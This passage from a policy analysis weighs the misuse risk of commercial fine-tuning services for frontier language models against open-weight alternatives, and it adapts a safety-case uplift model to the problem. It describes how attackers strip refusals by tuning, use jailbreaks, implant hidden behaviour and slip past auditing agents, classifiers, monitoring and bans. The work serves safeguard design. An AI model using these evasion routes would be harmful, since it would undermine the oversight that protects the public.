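The choice of tests may explain part of the disagreement. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found that open models trailed by 8 to 10 months on those with private questions, but by only 4 to 6 months on public ones. Developers may have trained their models on the public questions, so the private tests are probably the better guide. For example, Z.ai described the coding ability of its open model GLM-5.2 as roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment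 of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model scored 41.7% on an unpublished programming test, while Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%.

The UK AI Security Institute tested models on computer security, using 70 short tasks and simulated networks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that on the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, and on the networks, it matched those released just under seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a similar result from October for the newer GLM-5.3.

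| Evaluator | Published | Subject | Open models behind by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Overall ability | About 3 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | Overall ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Overall ability | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Computer security, GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Computer security, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

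A gap of a few months between open and closed models can mean a large difference in ability. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome. The strongest closed models ran code of their choosing in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did. The evaluators had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so an attacker would have to defeat those safeguards to get this advantage.

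Kimi K3 did better on a simulated company network, where it completed the whole 32-step attack in one of ten attempts. The two best closed models completed it in six and seven. That difference may matter little to an attacker who can keep trying, because ten independent attempts with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance of at least one success. On a real network, though, the failed attempts might alert the defenders.

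### Comparing open models with those customers can tune

These gaps compare open models with the strongest closed models, which customers mostly can't tune. Customers can tune GPT-4.1, from April 2025, and a version of GPT-5 from August 2025 that Microsoft offers. Microsoft announced in May 2026 that reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 was generally available to approved customers. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, an open model, was similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025. Epoch AI's average gap was about the distance between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5, which also suggests that open models have caught up with GPT-5. An attacker looking for general ability would therefore probably gain little by tuning one of these older closed models instead of an open one.

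Microsoft also sells fine-tuning of open models, including Llama 3.3 70B and gpt-oss-20b. The marginal-risk argument is strongest for these models, because an attacker can download the same weights.

This argument is harder to make for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Google released in September 2026, after the government tests described above. The model scored close to leading closed models on at least one benchmark. If it is also close to them in computer security, an attacker restricted to open models could be half a year behind a malicious customer of Google's service. Google could check this by testing Gemini 3.8 Flash against the best open models.

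To show how much access adds, a comparison would have to fine-tune both the closed and the open models, which Wallace and colleagues did not do. AISI made no special effort to draw out the open models' full ability, and CAISI left those models' refusal training in place. Someone with an open model's weights can train for longer than a service allows and edit the model directly, but would have to set up their own reinforcement learning system.

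### The evidence on biology

There is much less recent evidence on biology. CAISI's biology test measures whether a model answers sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers are correct. GLM-5.2 answered more of the questions than the American models did, so it is easier to misuse, but a developer can't tell from this how useful its help would be.

General science tests suggest a small gap between GLM-5.2 and closed models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4%, compared with 90.9% for Opus 4.8 and 95.5% for GPT-5.5. The gap was much wider on the Chrome flaws, where GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and the other two scored 38.1% and 40.7%.

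However, a model can know graduate-level science and still be worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, as the tuned gpt-oss was. OpenAI's study compared models on this kind of practical knowledge, but it dates from 2025 and covers only one of the closed models that Microsoft and Google offer for tuning, o4-mini. A developer that wants to use the marginal-risk argument for biology needs to repeat the comparison with current models.

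### Whether attackers would switch

The best open models need a lot of hardware. Dombrowski and colleagues could remove refusals from models of up to about 300 billion weights on one server with eight H100 chips. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to TechInformed, which would take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each. An attacker could rent several servers or store the weights less precisely, but couldn't run the model on an ordinary computer. Someone with less money can use a smaller model. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip caught up with the leading models within a year.

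Price probably won't keep many attackers on a closed service. AISI estimated that a long attempt on a simulated network cost $85 with Opus 4.6, a closed model, compared with $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which are both open. Tuning is cheap on a commercial service, but Google Cloud charges 1.5 times the normal price to use a tuned Gemini 3 model. Open models can already do serious work for modest sums. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

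The bigger difference is that a customer of a fine-tuning service leaves behind an account, a training file and possibly a record of every request, while nobody keeps such records for a model run on the attacker's own machine. In November 2026, Google Cloud introduced labels that let resellers attach an anonymous identifier to each user, so that Google can trace abuse to one person. Careful, skilled attackers therefore already have good reasons to choose an open model. The attackers who would use the closed service may be those least able to switch, which would make *g* smaller than a survey of all attackers would suggest.

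A provider can also withdraw a closed model, while copies of an open one stay in circulation. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 14 January 2027. Fine-tuned versions of these models will stop working at the same time. A developer that has underestimated the marginal risk of its service can therefore stop adding to that risk.

Some attacks target a particular closed model, so an open model is no substitute. Using Google's training reports to find text that manipulates Gemini requires access to Gemini, and recovering private text that GPT-4o memorised requires access to GPT-4o. The marginal-risk argument doesn't apply to these attacks, however good open models become.

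### When every developer points to the others

If every developer uses this argument, risk can keep rising without anyone ever adding much. Suppose a model must score 70 on some test to help with a severe attack, and the best model available scores 50. If each new release may score *δ* points more than the best existing one, then after *k* releases the best score can reach

50 + *k* × *δ*

With *δ* at 2, the tenth release reaches 70. Every developer along the way could truthfully say that its model added only 2 points.

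OpenAI concluded in its study that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability, and the next developer can include gpt-oss in the baseline of existing models. Closed models also help raise this baseline. For example, Kaunismaa and colleagues improved open models by training them on Claude's answers. A closed developer may therefore be pointing to alternatives that its own model helped create.

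One remedy is for a developer to promise in advance to compare every model it releases over several years with what attackers could do on a fixed date, such as 1 January 2026. In the example, the fifth release would then count as adding 10 points rather than 2. Clymer and colleagues' limit doesn't solve the problem by itself, because it covers only the harm that one deployment adds to existing risk.

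A fixed baseline might force a developer to close a service even when an equally dangerous open model is free to download, which would hurt honest customers and hardly slow attackers. It would be better to report how the service compares with both today's alternatives and the fixed baseline. The first comparison indicates whether closing the service would help, and the second indicates whether the overall danger has become unacceptable. If the danger is unacceptable but no single service adds much to it, developers or governments have to agree on a limit.

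Small additions to what attackers can do also accumulate within one company. Google Cloud made tuning of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite generally available in October 2026 and added Gemini 3.8 Flash in November. A company that compared each new offer only with its previous one might never find a large increase. It should add up the increases and compare the total with a limit for the whole service.

A comparison made at launch can soon be out of date. Two of the competing open models in OpenAI's study, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, came out too late for the outside biology tests. In 2026, the strongest open model in these security tests was GLM-5.2 in June and Kimi K3 in July, and by October GLM-5.3 led Epoch AI's security ranking. If a service keeps offering the same closed model, the developer's argument usually gets stronger as open models catch up. But the argument can fail as soon as the provider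 offers a newer model for tuning. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the jump that two closed models made in April 2026. A developer should therefore repeat the comparison every few months, and before it adds any model or training method.

### What tuning adds to prompting

A developer can make the same kind of comparison with prompting. If an attacker can already jailbreak the ordinary closed model, removing its refusals by fine-tuning may seem to add little. Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals as an upper limit on what attackers could get from jailbreaks or from splitting a harmful task into innocent questions. An attacker whose prompts always reached that limit would gain nothing from a model without refusals.

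Jailbreaks often don't give attackers a model's full capabilities. CAISI tried 30 public jailbreaks on GLM-5.2 with malicious security questions, and even the most effective one tended to make the answers less detailed. Jailbreaks also have to keep working throughout a long task. If a jailbroken model complies with each of 20 steps 90% of the time, and the attacker can't retry, it complies with all of them only 12% of the time. A model fine-tuned to remove its refusals might comply with each step 99% of the time, and it would then comply with all 20 steps 82% of the time.

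Some tasks don't require a jailbreak. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious security questions but none of the ten tasks that asked it to develop an attack without stating a harmful purpose. If a closed model behaved the same way, removing its refusals would add nothing on those tasks, and fine-tuning would help an attacker with them only by making the model better at them. Fine-tuning can also implant a hidden behaviour in the weights, or produce a model that people with no skill at jailbreaking can use.

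How much tuning adds also depends on how well the developer defends against jailbreaks. Tuning adds less if jailbreaks are easy, but then the ordinary chat service is already dangerous. If jailbreaks are hard, tuning may be the easiest way around the defences. A developer therefore can't claim in one part of its safety case that jailbreaks rarely work, and in another that tuning is harmless because attackers could use jailbreaks instead. The developer also has some power to fix jailbreaks, but none over an open model that someone else has released.

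## Arguing that safeguards keep a capable model within the limit

Some models are too capable for an inability argument and too far ahead of open models for a marginal-risk argument. To offer such a model for fine-tuning, a developer has to argue that its safeguards keep expected harm below its limit. Clymer and colleagues worked through this kind of argument for a hypothetical AI assistant. Their safety case doesn't cover customers who train the model, because the users in their example can only send prompts, but much of it can be adapted.

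### The claims in the example

Three claims support the top claim, which is that the assistant adds no more than *T* of some large-scale harm:

- The assistant could push the harm above *T* only by helping novices along one particular route, such as developing a pathogen.
- If the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its own procedures, the added harm along that route stays below *T*.
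- The safeguards do stay in place.

A novice has little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

One piece of evidence for the last claim is that nobody outside the developer seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. That is reasonable if outsiders can only type prompts. But a malicious customer of a fine-tuning service is both motivated and able, because training can remove the model's refusals.

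Most of the safety case supports the middle claim. Experts write the harmful requests for the red team, and the developer grades each answer the team obtains from 0 to 1, where 1 means the answer is as helpful as one from the model without safeguards. The developer then has a curve for each tester that shows how many requests they got answered in a given time.

Account bans would keep interrupting the testers, so the developer measures the effect of bans separately. In the main test, a tester who would have been banned keeps working, but the developer adds a time penalty. To set the penalty, another team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks, and experts adjust this time for illegal methods that the team can't try.

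### From red-team results to expected harm

Clymer and colleagues then use what they call an uplift model to turn these times into harm. The harm that the assistant adds is

*U* = *R*(safeguarded assistant) − *R*(no assistant)

and each risk *R* is

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) × *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the expected number of attempts per year, *D* is the average harm from a success, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after spending time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers persist. The integral is the average chance of success across all attempts. For example, if half the novices give up after one month, with a 0.5% chance of success, and the other half after four months, with a 1.5% chance, the average is 1%.

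Safeguards lower the risk by costing attackers time. If an attacker makes *Q* requests a day and needs an extra time *E*(*r*) to get *r* requests past the safeguards, then

*p*<sub>safeguarded</sub>(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*<sub>unsafeguarded</sub>(*r*/*Q*)

Suppose a novice needs 60 answers and makes two requests a day. Without safeguards, this takes 30 days. If getting past the safeguards adds a day to each request, it takes 90 days, and many novices will give up before then.

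The paper's equation 2, which gives the risk with no assistant, mistakenly uses the success curve for the unsafeguarded assistant. The paper's definitions make clear that it should use the curve for no assistant. Taken literally, the printed formula would mean that a safeguarded assistant could never add any risk.

The model also assumes that attempts are independent, that their number is fixed, and that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. Clymer and colleagues admit that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can choose the inputs so that errors overstate the risk. They call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

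### The one-month rule

After release, the red team keeps looking for weaknesses and may buy jailbreaks on the dark web, as an attacker would. If the uplift model predicts that the risk will exceed *T*, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

To check whether a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden failure of the safeguards, caused by the release of a universal jailbreak. This is a simple method that gets the same answer to any question as unrestricted access would. With their example inputs, the risk took three months to exceed *T*, because attackers needed time to make use of the model's help, so the developer had two months to spare. The choice of one month is arbitrary, though, and a month would be far too long if an attacker could cause severe harm within days.

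### What changes when customers can train the model

Clymer and colleagues' uplift model needs two changes to cover attacks through fine-tuning. Neither these changes nor the calculations that follow come from their paper.

One change concerns the cost of evading the safeguards. An attacker who relies on prompts may have to keep finding new jailbreaks, because the developer in the example retrains the assistant and its classifiers every 24 hours on the jailbreaks it has found. A malicious customer pays most of the cost at the start:

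*E*(*r*) = *F* + *c* × *r*

Here *F* is the time needed to get a harmful tuned model past the provider's checks, and *c* is the delay that remains on each request, mainly from filters on the model's answers. If *F* is 10 days and *c* is close to zero, the 60 answers take 40 days instead of 90. Retraining the ordinary assistant doesn't help, because the customer's tuned model is a separate copy. Updated classifiers can help if the provider applies them to that copy.

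The customer may also share the tuned model, so that other attackers don't have to spend the 10 days. Their attempts are then no longer independent, because one failure of the provider's checks helps all of them.

The other change concerns the worst case, because tuning can make a model more capable than the unsafeguarded assistant. For example, *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* mentions that tuning GPT-4o on expert demonstrations led to a then-leading score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs. In the original model, however, safeguards only delay the progress that an attacker would make with the unsafeguarded assistant, and the simulation likewise assumes that attackers get that assistant if every safeguard fails.

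The developer therefore has to replace *p*<sub>unsafeguarded</sub> with the success curve for a model with its refusals removed and dangerous training added. The red team's grading scale also needs a higher maximum, since an answer more helpful than the unsafeguarded model's would still score 1. To set that maximum, the developer could train a dangerous version itself, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

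Even with these changes, the risk model covers only attackers who want the AI's help. A sabotaged coding assistant harms people who aren't attempting anything dangerous, so the developer has to estimate that risk separately.

### A worked example

Suppose there are 5 serious attempts a year, each success causes 100 units of harm, and the developer's limit is 5 units of added harm a year. The table shows what would happen if every attacker had the same kind of help. All the numbers are invented.

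| What attackers have | Chance of success | Expected harm per year | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1% | 5 | 0 |
| Safeguarded model | 1.2% | 6 | 1 |
| Stripped model | 3% | 15 | 10 |
| Stripped and further trained model | 5% | 25 | 20 |

Now suppose that a share *m* of the attackers obtain the stripped and further trained model and the rest use the safeguarded one. Then

added harm = 5 × 100 × ((1 − *m*) × 1.2% + *m* × 5% − 1%) = 1 + 19*m*

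To stay within the limit, the developer must keep *m* below about 21%. If tuning could only remove refusals, the added harm would be 1 + 9*m*, and *m* could be as high as 44%.

At a 1% false positive rate, Egler and colleagues' auditing agent missed 43.8% of the malicious jobs. If every attacker submits one job and the agent is the only obstacle, *m* is also 43.8%. The added harm is then 9.3 units, nearly twice the limit, if attackers can train the model further, and 4.9 units, just within the limit, if they can only remove its refusals. The developer therefore can't tell whether its checks are good enough until it has measured how much ability a customer could add.

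The result is also sensitive to the guesses about the outside world. The largest acceptable *m* falls from 21% to about 8% if there are 10 attempts a year instead of 5, and rises to about 47% if each success does half as much harm. Clymer and colleagues point out that measures outside the AI system, such as hardening critical infrastructure, can also affect the calculation by reducing the harm or the chance of success.

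### Repeated attempts and bans

If each attacker makes three independent attempts, *m* rises to 82%. The added harm is then 16.6 units with further training and 8.4 without it, so the service exceeds its limit in both cases. To keep *m* below 21%, a check would have to catch more than 92% of malicious jobs if each attacker makes three attempts, and nearly 98% if each makes ten.

If the provider bans a customer after the first detection, and the ban holds, an attacker who needs only one successful job must succeed on the first attempt, so *m* falls back to 43.8%. This is enough if fine-tuning can only remove refusals, but not if it can also add dangerous abilities.

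Some banned attackers may return under another name. If a share *e* return after each ban, and each attacker makes at most three attempts, then

*m* = 0.438 × (1 + 0.562*e* + (0.562*e*)²)

Even in the easier case, where *m* can be as high as 44%, *e* must be no more than about 2.6%, so at least 97 of every 100 bans would have to hold.

Identity checks make it harder for a banned customer to return. OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organisation, and may block people who try repeatedly. An attacker could still recruit someone else or use a stolen account. Anthropic found that the networks reselling access to Claude replaced each banned account with a new one, and that one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. A novice working alone couldn't run such a network, but might be able to buy access from one.

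Most flags are likely to be false alarms, so the provider could pause new jobs from a flagged account until someone reviews it, and ban the customer only if the reviewer confirms abuse.

A provider also has to recognise when a customer has divided up an attempt. Shah and colleagues give the example of bank customers who split large transactions to stay below a $10,000 reporting threshold. Lawmakers responded by making the splitting itself a crime. A malicious customer could similarly spread attempts over several accounts, so the provider needs to link accounts that share payment details or training data.

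### The premises and the evidence they need

The calculation gives a misleadingly low risk if any of the following premises is false.

| Premise | Evidence the developer needs |
|---|---|
| One attack can't easily beat all the defences | Tests of complete attacks against every defence together, including how often one defence misses the attacks that beat another |
| The testers are at least as effective as real attackers | Hostile tuning jobs by skilled testers with realistic budgets, expert training data and months to work |
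| Monitoring covers the tuned models | Miss rates measured on tuned models' answers, and a count of accounts with reduced monitoring |
| The provider can withdraw dangerous models in time | Timed drills, a record of every tuned model's origin, and agreements with any cloud company that hosts the models |

### When one attack beats several defences

Suppose that monitoring a tuned model's use would stop 70% of attackers who got past the auditing agent. The share who succeed is

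*P*(both fail) = *P*(agent misses) × *P*(monitoring misses, given that the agent missed)

If the defences fail independently, *m* is 43.8% × 30%, or about 13%, and the added harm is 3.5 units, which is within the limit. But if monitoring misses 90% of the attacks that beat the agent, *m* is about 39% and the added harm is 8.5 units.

Shah and colleagues recommend combining several detection techniques because the techniques fail somewhat independently, but they note that research on combining them had not measured how much it helps. Some attacks on fine-tuning services support their view. For example, hiding harmful examples in an otherwise harmless file may get past a check on the data, but it doesn't hide the model's answers from a monitor.

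Other attacks could defeat checks on both training data and answers. If a provider uses the same classifier for both, text that the classifier doesn't recognise as harmful will pass both checks. Harm spread across innocent-looking examples also gets past both if they assess each example or answer on its own.

According to AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, testing every safeguard at once is often impractical, so developers can test components separately and combine the results. This works well for the delay caused by a ban, which the developer can add to the time an attack takes. Miss rates are harder to combine, because separate tests don't show how often two defences miss the same attack. A developer can still avoid testing everything together by taking the attacks that beat one defence and trying them on the next.

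### Testers and real attackers

Clymer and colleagues want testers who are more competent on average than the novices they represent. The developer pays testers bonuses for success, replaces those who perform much worse than the others, and avoids giving them shares in the company, which would profit from a favourable result. The people who build the safeguards don't see the test requests in advance. Shah and colleagues would give testers extra advantages, which can include less strict defences during the test.

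Comparing averages is less reassuring for a fine-tuning service, because one expert customer can supply a tuned model to many novices. The developer then needs to know what the best attacker could achieve. Even the novice's $30,000 budget would buy 250 tuning jobs at the average price of $120 that Egler and colleagues paid.

Short tests are also misleading because fine-tuning attacks take so much work up front. Clymer and colleagues extrapolate from the testers' results with a smooth trend line. A tester using prompts might get a few more answers every day, which gives the developer a trend to follow. But a tester using fine-tuning might get nothing for nine weeks and every answer in the tenth, so a developer that stopped the test after eight weeks would wrongly conclude that the defences were holding.

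If the testers were a fair sample of real attackers, a small number would be enough to support the limit in the worked example. If all 13 failed, the developer could be about 95% confident that *m* was below 21%. Finding a fair sample is much harder, partly because real attackers can copy published research. The developer would have to repeat the test whenever researchers published a new attack. Shah and colleagues say that methods for turning such tests into a clear number for a release decision are still underdeveloped, and they expect early safety cases to rely heavily on qualitative evidence.

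### Who monitors a tuned model

Microsoft filters the prompts and answers of tuned models as it does for base models, and also looks for repeated signs of abuse. When it finds them, an AI model may review a sample of the customer's traffic, and so may Microsoft employees. Approved customers can have human review and the storage of their prompts and answers switched off, although automated review may continue. OpenAI doesn't get access to the prompts, answers or training data of Microsoft's customers, so it can't independently check how much abuse of its models Microsoft misses.

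Amazon's rules for storing traffic depend on the model. For most OpenAI models, AWS keeps traffic its classifiers flag for up to 30 days, and eligible customers can ask it to keep nothing. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, it generally keeps all traffic for up to 30 days and may have people review what the classifiers flag. Customers eligible for a special programme are exempt until the end of 2026. AWS doesn't share the stored traffic with the models' developers.

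That arrangement has changed quickly. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported in June that customers could use the model only if they let Amazon send their prompts and the model's answers to Anthropic. For every earlier model on Amazon's service, this data had stayed with Amazon. AWS now calls the sharing option a legacy mode and says that some developers require Amazon to carry out human review if it offers their models. A developer could set the same condition for tuned versions of its model and ask for regular reports on the findings.

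Even a few exemptions from monitoring can matter, because attackers will look for them. In the example with independent defences, monitoring has to cover at least 74% of attackers to keep *m* below 21%. A provider that monitors 95% of its customers could still fall short of 74% if malicious customers could easily get exemptions.

Monitoring is also less useful when an attacker needs only a few answers. If a monitor has an independent 10% chance of catching each harmful request, it has a 99.5% chance of catching at least one of 50 requests, but only a 27% chance of catching at least one of three. Clymer and colleagues say their kind of safety case is difficult to make for harms that need only a few requests.

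### Withdrawing tuned models in time

Suppose a working attack on the fine-tuning service becomes public, and the share of attackers who have a further trained model without refusals rises from zero by 10 percentage points a month. In the worked example, the added harm reaches the limit after about two months. If fine-tuning could only remove refusals, the harm would take more than four months to reach the limit. A developer that takes a month to respond therefore has about a month to notice the attack.

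After fixing its check on training data, the provider would still have to find the malicious models that had already passed, and it might no longer have the training data, which is the best evidence. AWS doesn't keep customers' training data after a tuning job ends, so it can't run an improved check on old files. Microsoft's customers can delete their training data at any time, and the service's log doesn't record how close a tuned model came to failing its safety evaluation.

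A provider in this position can still test the stored models. Testing should work fairly well if the newly discovered attack produces recognisable behaviour, because the testers would know what to look for. It would work badly against hidden behaviour, since Egler and colleagues' agent detected very little without the training file. The provider could prepare by saving the agent's report on each job before deleting the customer's data.

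Withdrawing every tuned model at once would be quicker, but it would disrupt honest customers. Microsoft has encouraged customers to rely on long support. According to davevoutila on the company's blog, they can deploy tuned versions of GPT-4o until 31 March 2027, and tuned versions of GPT-4.1 for a year after training ends. Even when OpenAI retires a model early for safety reasons, it promises as much notice as reasonably possible. A long notice period would also give an attacker more time to use a dangerous model.

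A provider could limit the disruption by suspending only the suspicious models and applying stricter filters to the rest until it had retested them. AWS reserves the right to suspend customers who break its terms or don't answer questions about possible abuse. That right helps against customers AWS already suspects, but a provider responding to a new attack also needs the right to suspend models whose owners have done nothing visibly wrong.

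After a model is withdrawn, an attacker may still have instructions it gave, or an open model trained on its answers. In computer security, a capable model might find a flaw and help exploit it within days, and Clymer and colleagues leave such fast threats as an open question. The provider would have to stop these attacks before releasing the tuned model to the customer. One option, suggested by Shah and colleagues, is for the customer to submit the data to an internal team that tunes the model and tests it before release. This would be too slow and expensive for every job, but a provider could reserve it for its most capable models and the most sensitive subjects.
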